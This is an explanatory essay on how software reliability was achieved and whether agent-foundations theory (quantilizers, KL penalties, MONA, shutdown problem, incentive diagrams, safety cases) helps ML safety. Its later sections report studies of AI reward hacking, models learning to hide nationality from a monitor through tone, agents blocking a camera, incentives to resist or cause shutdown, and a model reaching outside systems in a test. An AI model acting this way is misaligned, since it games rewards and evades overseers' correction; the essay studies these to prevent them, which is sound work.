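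At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers used inspections on a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and tests of the individual parts found another 8. Acceptance tests and the first six months of use found no more. The work took 46.5 programmer-days instead of a predicted 62, though the prediction came from an estimating program, not a second team.

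In 1994 Fenton and colleagues called inspections the cheapest and most effective way to find faults, and said this was one of the few points on which empirical studies agreed. Adams's data give reason for some caution about how much this helps customers, because removing 38 percent of a program's faults hardly helps them if those faults all rarely cause failures. Fagan's operating-system figures don't include failures in use.

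### Four teams that wrote their tests first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a failing test, then just enough code to pass it, and repeats this every few minutes. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, reviews a study by Nachiappan Nagappan, who also worked on Microsoft's assertion study, and three colleagues. They compared each of four TDD teams, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with a team that didn't use TDD. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the two teams in each pair worked on the same product, in the same languages and under the same higher-level manager.

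Chang reports that TDD lowered defect density by 60 to 90 percent, while the study's own summary gives 40 to 90 percent. A table reproduced by Kelly, in *Study on benefits of TDD*, explains the discrepancy, since the higher range fits only the Microsoft teams:

| Team using TDD | Defect density, as a share of the other team's | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| IBM drivers | 61% | 39% |
| Microsoft Windows | 38% | 62% |
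| Microsoft MSN | 24% | 76% |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 9% | 91% |

Managers estimated that development took 15 to 35 percent longer. Nagappan told Chang that better code greatly reduces maintenance costs after release, but the study counted defects found before release.

These differences are large, and the teams didn't know that anyone would study them. But the Microsoft teams, at least, had chosen TDD themselves, and as Aranda points out, nobody monitored whether they followed it. Teams that choose a demanding practice may also be more careful in other ways, as may programmers who write many assertions.

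It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from writing tests first or from writing more of them. *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, by Maximilien and Williams, describes an earlier project that cut defects by about half, but its developers had tested the comparison system only ad hoc. In *What Makes Testing Work*, Thomson, Holcombe and Simons studied nine teams and found that two of the best three followed a documented testing strategy. Testing would explain the improvement either way, so this uncertainty does little to weaken the process explanation.

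A bigger problem is that TDD is too rare to explain why software in general is usable. Gross (2020) cites an analysis of 256,572 public GitHub projects, which found that 0.8 percent practiced TDD strictly, and a study of 2,443 developers over two and a half years, which found that 1.7 percent did.

How a company organizes its people may matter more. Chang describes a study of Windows that predicted which components were prone to failure, using measures such as how many groups had contributed to a component and how its engineers fitted into the reporting structure. Of the components these measures flagged, 85 percent were failure-prone, and they flagged 85 percent of all failure-prone components. Measures of the code itself and the share of the code that tests had run were both worse predictors. This supports the process explanation, although a difficult component may both fail often and need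 help from many groups.

### Random programs and a proved compiler

C compilers allow a fairer comparison, because many teams have written compilers that do the same job. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If the versions from two compilers print the same number and the version from a third prints a different one, the third compiler is probably wrong.

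"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 new bugs in 11 compilers, found over three years with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. The commercial ones, popular products from strong teams, failed both ways within a few hours. We would expect this pattern if testing and process explain reliability, because Csmith combines features of C in ways that ordinary programmers and standard tests rarely do.

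One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues had largely proved correct with a proof tool. It mistranslated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in parentheses is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1, but CompCert's version returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof didn't cover. Two other test programs exposed a mistake in CompCert's formal description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. So the proof applied to a machine slightly different from the real one, as with the overflow in Bentley's binary search.

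Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which optimizes code, though they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. Leroy responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had turned up no wrong-code bugs in the newest version. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, notes on his blog that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

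Every compiler faced the same kind of test, so the result is good evidence that proof adds something that ordinary testing and years of use did not. But CompCert also differs from the other compilers in that it accepts only a subset of C and was built by a small group of experts.

The other compilers also improved once someone tested them this way. LLVM's developers usually fixed a reported bug within a week. Between versions 1.9 and 2.8, its rate of wrong-code errors on Csmith's programs fell from about 0.2 percent to 0.0002 percent. In July 2019 Regehr tweeted that a million tests overnight had found no crash or mistranslation in LLVM. So a compiler without a proof can do about as well as CompCert on this test if its developers have a good enough testing tool and keep fixing the bugs it finds. However, after years of testing with one tool, the remaining bugs tend to be ones it can't trigger.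 CompCert's proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

Testing may also have to start over after a redesign. GCC's crash rate rose about a hundredfold with version 4.0.0, which changed much of the compiler's internal design, and took several versions to come down again.

Redundancy protects well against broken hardware, but its protection against programming errors depends on how differently the copies were written. Voting among compilers, for example, works only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but they cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program shared many errors. A backup that runs identical software protects even less, as the Ariane 5 crash showed.

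### Bugs around the proved parts

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines. Each had a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
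| Tools used to check the proof or build the program | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Proved protocol | 0 |

One system's server was written as if a single call to the operating system would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of the request arrived. In another system, a build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed. The tool then reported any program as correct, even one that asserted something false.

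Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no error in the protocols themselves. They explain that a proved part can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. For comparison, they read a year's bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 bugs in the corresponding protocols, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger, have many more features and users, and were studied differently.

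Those 12 were about 2 percent of the 555 bugs. Management tools and storage on individual machines accounted for 390. A perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented few of the known bugs, though a protocol error can be unusually serious because it can corrupt every copy of the data.

A formal specification may help even without a proof of the code. Raft, one of the protocols in the study, has a specification in TLA+. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses errors that programmers made in turning the design into code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a reason to emphasize such errors, but it still estimates that there would have been many orders of magnitude more bugs without a formal specification. This estimate is a guess, because nobody wrote the same software without a specification for comparison.

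### Why the credit is hard to divide

Process and theory have been mixed from the start. Haigh argues that researchers such as Dijkstra briefly saw "software engineering", the subject of a 1968 NATO conference, as a way to give programming a mathematical foundation. According to Fenton and colleagues, Peter Naur, who co-edited the conference proceedings, later found in a small experiment that formal notation often led to more defects.

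Tests and inspections both need some statement of what a program should do. Fagan defined an error as anything that causes a malfunction or prevents "expected or previously specified results". Proof research deserves little credit for such statements, because a programmer can know that 17 divided by 5 is 3 remainder 2 without having heard of postconditions.

The methods of reasoning are a better argument for theory. *Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2007) lists inspection for program correctness and Mills's technique of reading by stepwise abstraction among the variations on Fagan's method. Csmith has to generate programs with only one correct meaning, although its tests don't require the right answer in advance. To do so, it analyzes where each pointer could lead and relies on a standard that lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior. Many of the crashes it caused were failed assertions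 inside the compilers.

Tools also now do some of the checking that people used to do. Inspectors using Fagan's checklist checked whether each call to another module passed all required parameters correctly, and errors in connections between modules usually made up 18 percent of the total. A type checker now catches some of these errors before inspection begins.

Companies also tend to adopt several practices at once. All the code in Fagan's operating-system study was structured, so his inspectors benefited from that too. NASA's software laboratory studied object-oriented programming on projects that also used the language Ada and reused much more code, and couldn't separate the effects of the three.

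Gerhart, Craigen and Ralston surveyed the use of formal methods in industry and, as quoted by Fenton and colleagues, found it "impossible to allocate payoffs" between formal methods and other factors, such as the quality of the people. In one of the survey's cases, engineers respecified parts of IBM's transaction system CICS in a formal notation called Z. Participants claimed that this saved almost $5.5 million and reduced failures by 60 percent, but Fenton and colleagues could find no published data to support either figure.

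They thought that software research had got off to a bad start because researchers would describe a method, work out its benefits by argument and then recommend it. They wanted people to ask five questions about any claim:

- Does it rest on data?
- Did the researchers design the experiment correctly?
- Did they study a real situation or a toy one?
- Did they measure the right thing?
- Did the study run for long enough?

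Hoare's argument that theory improved reliability fails the first question because he had no error counts. The TDD study was realistic but had a weak design. The compiler study does well on most of the questions, but it measured performance on random programs rather than the ones people compile.

Even perfect data might not yield a single share for each cause. Suppose testing alone leaves 100 errors in a program, and that adding inspections, a type checker or both would leave these numbers:

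| | Without a type checker | With a type checker |
|---|---|---|
| Without inspections | 100 | 50 |
| With inspections | 40 | 30 |

In this invented example, inspections remove 60 errors if the team has no type checker, but only 20 if it has one. Type checking removes 50 errors without inspections and 10 with them. The overlap is realistic, because both methods catch wrong parameters. How much of the reliability is due to inspections therefore depends on what the team would otherwise have been doing.

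### A comparison that could settle more

Researchers could fill in that table with real numbers by giving many similar teams the same specification, assigning them at random to the four combinations, and counting failures in use as well as faults. They would also try unusual inputs, where the two explanations differ most.

Such a study would be expensive. The Cleanroom experiment had 15 student teams and still gave mostly unclear results. The study would also have to run for years, because new methods take time to learn. NASA's first Ada projects did worse than its FORTRAN ones, and Ada's advantage appeared only after each team had finished about three Ada projects.

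Large companies could run cheaper experiments on code they already have. When Google turned on the checks in its hardened C++ library, the programs, programmers and tests stayed largely the same. If it had started with a random half of its services, it could have credited any difference in later failures between the halves to the checks. A company could study process the same way, by sending a random half of its low-risk changes through a full inspection and the rest through its usual quick review. Doing this separately for typed and untyped code would also show how much the benefits of types and inspection overlap.

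## Agent-foundations concepts used as design disciplines in machine learning

Agent foundations is theoretical research, motivated by AI alignment, on the goals, decisions and reasoning of idealized agents. A standard example is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how well an outcome fits the agent's goals. No real AI system works exactly like this. But companies train language models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward actions more likely, and heavy training of this kind pushes a model closer to the idealized agent. Some researchers have therefore turned ideas about ideal agents into design disciplines, which are rules for building something that make a wanted property easier to reason about, as Rust's ownership rule does for memory safety.

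### Quantilizers

Maximizing a utility function goes wrong when the function leaves something out. An agent that cares only about making money on the stock market might crash the market. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

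The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any cost that is never negative, this gives:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, one of which causes a disaster. If we count the disaster as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, the expected harm of the person's action is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. It picks at random from the ten top-ranked actions, so the disastrous one has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being picked. A maximizer would take that action every time if it ranked first. The bound holds even if nobody knows which action is dangerous.

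The guarantee weakens quickly over several decisions. Two choices in a row with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Quantilization also requires a base distribution that is safe enough, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in agent foundations, raises the question of where one would come from.

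Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested a simpler rule that works in training. You rank recordings of people doing a task by the stated reward, then train an agent to imitate only the best fraction. Carey deliberately chose rewards that didn't match the real goal:

| Task | Stated reward | What the reward-maximizing agent did | Quantilizer compared with imitating everyone |
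|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger values |
| Play pinball without a known trick | Game score | Used the trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

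The quantilizers beat the reward-maximizing agents on all three tasks. Plain imitation, which was also a baseline, beat the quantilizers in two of the three comparisons, although Carey's summary says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". Taylor's guarantee covered only the pinball game, where the quantilizers did worse than imitation.

Taylor's influence on this line of work is well documented. Carey credits her with the method, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which analyzes quantilizers in reinforcement learning, thanks her for comments. Carey also notes that another group, working on planning, independently developed the same method in 2017, so resemblance alone wouldn't prove influence. Quantilizers may not be developed much further, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites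 Taylor for the idea of optimizing less strongly, but predicts that the lost performance will outweigh the benefits.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

A more common practice looks similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company collects people's judgments of a language model's answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It then trains the language model to maximize this score:

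average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's behavior has moved from the old model's. For each answer, you take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and average over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets how much weight the divergence gets.

The penalty for moving a model too far from its starting point exists because the reward model makes mistakes. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that if training moves a model too far, the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which they called over-optimization.

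A quantilizer limits the change in every action's probability, whereas a limit on KL divergence restricts only an average. Suppose the starting model gives a useless answer once in a billion responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000,000. If training raises the answer's frequency to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6, more than 300 times as much, yet it could give that answer at most once in ten million responses.

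Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. A model can then get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and still be no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true quality of the answers, the penalty works, and the model becomes more useful as the penalty is loosened.

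Kwa and colleagues also studied picking at random from all answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, raising the threshold far enough leaves the answers no better on average than the starting model's.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for answers with unusually high scores. A model that gave the highest-scoring answer 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible answers. Gao's result also remains unexplained, since light-tailed errors unrelated to quality shouldn't cause over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are related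 to quality, in which case the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of this kind of training.

KL penalties resemble an agent-foundations concept put into practice, but they did not come from agent foundations. Reinforcement learning researchers were already limiting KL divergence to keep their estimates reliable during training. Later theoretical work showed when this practice can fail, and it also suggests capping the reward. A cap has its own drawbacks, because an agent trading stocks under one would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

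### MONA and short-horizon training

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. It is harder to spot when it takes several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to prevent this by changing which rewards count toward each action:

```
ordinary training:  reward now + all later rewards
MONA:               reward now + approval
```

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains a model to optimize only one step ahead, while an overseer approves each action based on a prediction of how useful it will be later. This approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

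In the team's first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. Suppose, using made-up figures, that thorough tests earn 0.9 and the program then earns 0.6, while trivially simple tests also earn 0.9 and the program then earns 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the model learns to write simple tests, which total 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no incentive to make its later work easier.

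Over ten training runs with each method, the results largely matched this prediction. Models trained the ordinary way wrote simple tests and earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. In the made-up applications, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality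 did not affect its decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues used a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality, and they conclude that current systems can learn to hide their reasoning from monitors. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still left it out. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it may not have been avoiding the monitor.

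The third experiment was a simple grid game. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push both boxes in, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

MONA's results depend heavily on how the overseer arrives at the approval. In the loan task, the hidden hints came back when the team calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and checking the result. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected test answers. And it gives up good plans that no overseer would recognize, such as move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first. For these reasons, and because reward hacking is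 still fairly easy to detect, Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA in today's systems.

Their paper documents several influences. It says approval has a similar aim to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that do whatever their overseer would approve of. It mentions quantilizers only as related work. It also cites a 2012 engineering precedent in which researchers used human feedback to train agents that looked only one step ahead.

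### Agents that accept being shut down

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The paper studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and lists five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It shouldn't prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

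An agent can be given one utility function for normal work and another, which rewards shutting down, for when someone presses a shutdown button. If the agent expects less utility from shutting down than from normal work, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it expects more, it has a reason to get the button pressed. A method called utility indifference is meant to balance the two by adjusting the agent's utility after a press to match what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

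Soares and colleagues showed how this fails, using a coin toss. The agent's normal goal gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can either watch the coin or first build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails:

| Action | When the button stays unpressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | Heads or tails | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Build the arm | Heads only | 10 |

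With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The compensation for a press is therefore 10, and the agent gets 10 either way. So it builds the arm and shuts itself down whenever the coin lands tails. Utility indifference also fails the requirement about new agents, because the agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey the button.

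Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose theorems build on theirs, has tried to work out what would replace it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews one of these theorems. The theorem assumes, among other things, that an agent has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by working backward from its last choice. Such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by running, and try to cause shutdown if it expects to do worse. The review notes that philosophers have challenged several of these assumptions.

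Thornley's own proposal gives up a different one, completeness, which says that an agent faced with two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. His agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose it can collect 2 coins in a one-hour run or 3 in a two-hour run, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a fourth coin to the longer run would make it prefer that run. Because it has no preferences between runs of different lengths, it still prefers neither, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. It does prefer 3 coins to 2 when the runs are the same length, which keeps it useful.

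In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues turned this into a training rule. Agents collected coins in grid worlds, where they could press a button to delay shutdown, and their reward shrank if they kept choosing the same length of run. They learned to choose different lengths at random while still collecting coins effectively, which shows that the rule can produce the intended behavior in a toy setting. However, the agents were still learning to earn reward, and the reward favored variety, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a more capable agent would leave its shutdown button alone.

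*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with an agent that is unsure what people want. Soares and colleagues had argued that uncertainty alone isn't enough. In their example, an agent tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would learn the answer from people but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

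### Reading a diagram of incentives

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues offered a way to find bad incentives before training starts. You draw a diagram of the agent's decision, its rewards and the other relevant parts of the world, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. When the agent makes only one decision, it can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a reward.

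Here is a diagram for the first MONA experiment, simplified to cover only the decision about the tests:

```
write the tests  →  score for the tests
write the tests  →  tests in use  →  score for the program
```

In ordinary training, both scores count toward the decision. The first route gives the model an incentive to affect the score for the tests, as the designers intended. The second route passes through the tests in use, so the model also has an incentive to choose tests that the program can easily pass.

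With MONA, the score for the program no longer counts toward this decision, so the second route doesn't end in a reward and the incentive to make the tests easy disappears. The first route remains, so the model could still gain by misleading whoever scores the tests. Farquhar and colleagues prove this result for any number of steps.

The diagram also explains why the hidden hints returned in the loan experiment. Making approval depend on the frozen copy's decision created a new path from the rewritten application, through that decision, to the reward. Leaving out an arrow on that path would make the training look safer than it is. *Agent Incentives* (2021) makes this point with pairs of diagrams that fit the same probabilities. In each pair, only the diagram with the full causal structure shows the incentives correctly.

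According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the 2019 definitions overstated agents' incentives because they included events that an agent couldn't bring about. Even with the corrected definitions, a diagram shows only what training rewards. A model might hack its reward for another reason, such as habits from earlier training.

The influence on MONA is well documented. Farquhar had already worked with the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which he wrote with Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, and the MONA paper thanks Everitt for conversations about applying it. But this influence is on other research, and no company appears to have said publicly that it used such a diagram to decide how to train a released model.

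### Runtime rules for AI agents

Companies control their AI agents mostly with methods that come from software engineering. A runtime rule checks each action before the agent carries it out, much as a precondition checks a call. A simple one might be:

```
before   delete(file)
require  file is in the project folder, and the user has allowed deletions
if not   block the action and alert a person
```

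A precondition on an agent's actions can be written without a theory of the agent's goals, but like any precondition, it stops only what its author thought of. An agent may also do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that came to light when staff used a model built for long tasks. Following the familiar process of fixing failures found in use, OpenAI paused access and added several safeguards, including monitoring of whole sequences of actions, before restoring limited access.

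A month later, OpenAI tightened its rules again after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports stricter limits on network access and permissions, and a rule that halts a flagged process if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes.

Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to rely on restrictions like these. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted agents that had no incentive to misbehave, because a very capable agent might find a way around any barrier. That worry is reasonable for future systems, but the barriers are available now, and nobody has yet built a capable agent that meets all five of their requirements. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend more monitoring for current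 systems, but they warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, since this could teach a model to avoid detection.

### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI training, where the danger can arise before anyone releases the model. An invented example shows the general form:

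```
claim     this training run is acceptably safe
  because   the agent cannot reach outside networks
            evidence: skilled testers tried to break out and failed
  and       if it did, someone would stop it within minutes
            evidence: timed drills
```

A reviewer can check each part separately, as with Turing's column totals. But the parts together are not a proof, because the testers may have missed a way out and a drill may be easier than a real emergency.

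OpenAI's other safety documents also draw on engineering and management traditions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among the sources of its approach to risk. A result from agent foundations could still become part of a safety case. For example, the theorem about MONA could support a claim that training doesn't reward a certain kind of multi-step hack, provided someone also showed that the diagram included every way that outcomes affect approval.

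## Whether alignment theory could pay off in the same indirect way

Citing the MONA theorem in a safety case would be a direct use of alignment theory. Most programmers who benefit from proof research never cite any of it. For agent foundations to help engineers in that indirect way, something like this argument has to hold:

1. Research on program proof helped programmers who never wrote a proof.
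2. Research on idealized agents resembles it in the respects that made this possible.
3. So research on idealized agents may help engineers who never use its theorems.

This argument is a reconstruction from similar published ones. The first premise is true at least of generic types, which Milner worked out for a proof checker's programming language and programmers now use in Java and TypeScript. The second premise is much more doubtful.

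### Kosoy's engines and Altair's computers

Vanessa Kosoy gives three reasons for wanting a mathematical theory of agents in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). First, researchers could prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers do with protocols, though she adds that a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Second, they could better judge whether an experimental result will carry over to larger or different systems. The third reason is indirect, that even people who never calculate anything with the theory would have better intuitions and vocabulary, just as knowing what heat, work and entropy are makes it easier to think about engines.

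Incentive diagrams show how alignment theory might pay off indirectly. An engineer who has seen one can ask whether easier tests would earn the model more reward later, without drawing the diagram or proving anything. But engineers can also learn such concepts outside alignment theory. Goodhart's law, for example, is named after an economist who was writing about monetary policy.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares agent foundations to the theory of what machines can compute, not to program proof. He doubts that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper on computation. He thinks agent foundations researchers likewise already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it, and he finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help.

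An anonymous commenter replied that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Another commenter pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed ideas that began as theory, including information theory and Turing machines.

The first commenter made a stronger point about feedback. An algorithm can be provably fast in principle and still be far too slow to run, which you can't learn from the theorem alone. Program proof had practical feedback from the start, because Hoare could try his rules on a short program and see how tedious the result was. Altair says that existing AI models can't provide such feedback, since they don't yet show the phenomenon he studies. But Carey tested quantilizers on existing systems and found that plain imitation often did better, which Taylor's theorem gave no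 reason to expect.

### What agent theory would have to match

Type checking is probably the most successful practice with roots in proof research, and it had several advantages:

| Condition | How type checking meets it |
|---|---|
| Someone can state the property precisely | A short list of rules defines which programs are well typed |
| A tool can check it piece by piece | The checker can examine one function using only the types of the others |
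| The check is cheap | It takes seconds, and the programmer writes no proof |
| Builders can restrict what they build | The compiler rejects programs that break the rules, including some harmless ones |
| Ideas have time to spread | Milner published in 1978, and TypeScript appeared in 2012 |

A practice can spread without meeting all five conditions, but they seem to matter. Contracts are harder to state and often harder to check, and most of the C# contracts that researchers examined required only that some data be present.

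### Stating the property

Richard Ngo doubted that agent theory could meet the first condition. He contrasted momentum, which has a short equation, with evolutionary fitness, which is just as important in biology but depends on the whole organism and its surroundings, so nobody can write a short formula for it. He was skeptical of "realism about rationality," his name for the view that intelligence is more like momentum. In an exchange quoted under Altair's post, he warned that people who hold this view might spend a long time on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds something close to the view he criticized.

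The same discussion quotes Nate Soares, one of the main advocates of agent foundations, who expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If he is right, a theorem about agents that maximize a utility function may not describe them. Program proofs also rely on idealizations, as Bentley's binary search showed, but there we know exactly where the idealization fails, because 32-bit arithmetic matches ordinary arithmetic until a number gets too large. Nobody knows where a trained model stops behaving like an ideal agent.

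Soares and Benya Fallenstein defended working on idealized agents in a 2014 research agenda for MIRI by comparing it to work on chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by working through every possible continuation. No real computer could do this, but his description clarified the problem, and later programs searched part of the same tree of moves.

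Type checking suggests another answer to Ngo. A type checker is useful even though it doesn't define what a good program is. Perhaps theorists can likewise define one narrow property of an agent, such as Thornley's lack of preference between short and long runs, without defining intelligence.

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* explains why a narrow property may not be enough. Suppose the designer of some secure equipment makes sure that the radio signal it leaks has zero correlation with the signal inside. An attacker may still learn something, because correlation measures only one kind of relationship. Here is a small example, in which the inside signal takes each of three values equally often and the leaked signal is its square:

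| Signal inside | Leaked signal |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

The correlation is exactly zero because the positive and negative cases cancel out, but an attacker who receives a 0 still knows that the inside signal is 0. The designer should have required zero mutual information, which means that the leaked signal contains no information about the inside one, however cleverly an attacker analyzes it. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name" and thinks alignment needs one for concepts like goals and optimization.

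Ordinary assertions don't need to be this exact. The assertion in TimSort was useful even though it didn't check whether the list ended up sorted, because nothing pushed the program to exploit that gap. But training pushes a model toward whatever earns reward. In the loan experiment, a rule against naming the applicant's nationality would have been too narrow, since the model learned to convey it through tone. A partial definition that is good at catching programmers' mistakes may therefore fail when training optimizes against it.

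### Checking something that nobody wrote

Maurer could prove a program one subroutine at a time because each had its own precondition and postcondition. A neural network computes its answers from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody has written a postcondition for any group of them. The software around the network has separate parts, so runtime rules work there, but little in those rules comes from agent theory.

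Some of the theory's guarantees also weaken as you combine them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action at most 100 times likelier, but this limit multiplies with every choice. After ten choices in a row it reaches 10²⁰, which is hardly a limit. Type safety, by contrast, doesn't weaken when you combine well-typed functions.

Testing can't make up for this, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are just 20 words or pieces long. The division program also has far too many inputs to test, but its text is short enough that a few lines of reasoning can cover them all.

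In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a way to get such a text out of a network. His team trained a network to add numbers, then used an automated method to produce Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. They translated the code into Dafny and proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks the approach could go further.

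In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would gladly use the software where it does, but he expects some tasks will still require a learned system. People could already write programs for addition, so it isn't one of those tasks. Nobody has yet turned a large language model into a short, readable program that does everything the model does.

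### Restricting training instead of behavior

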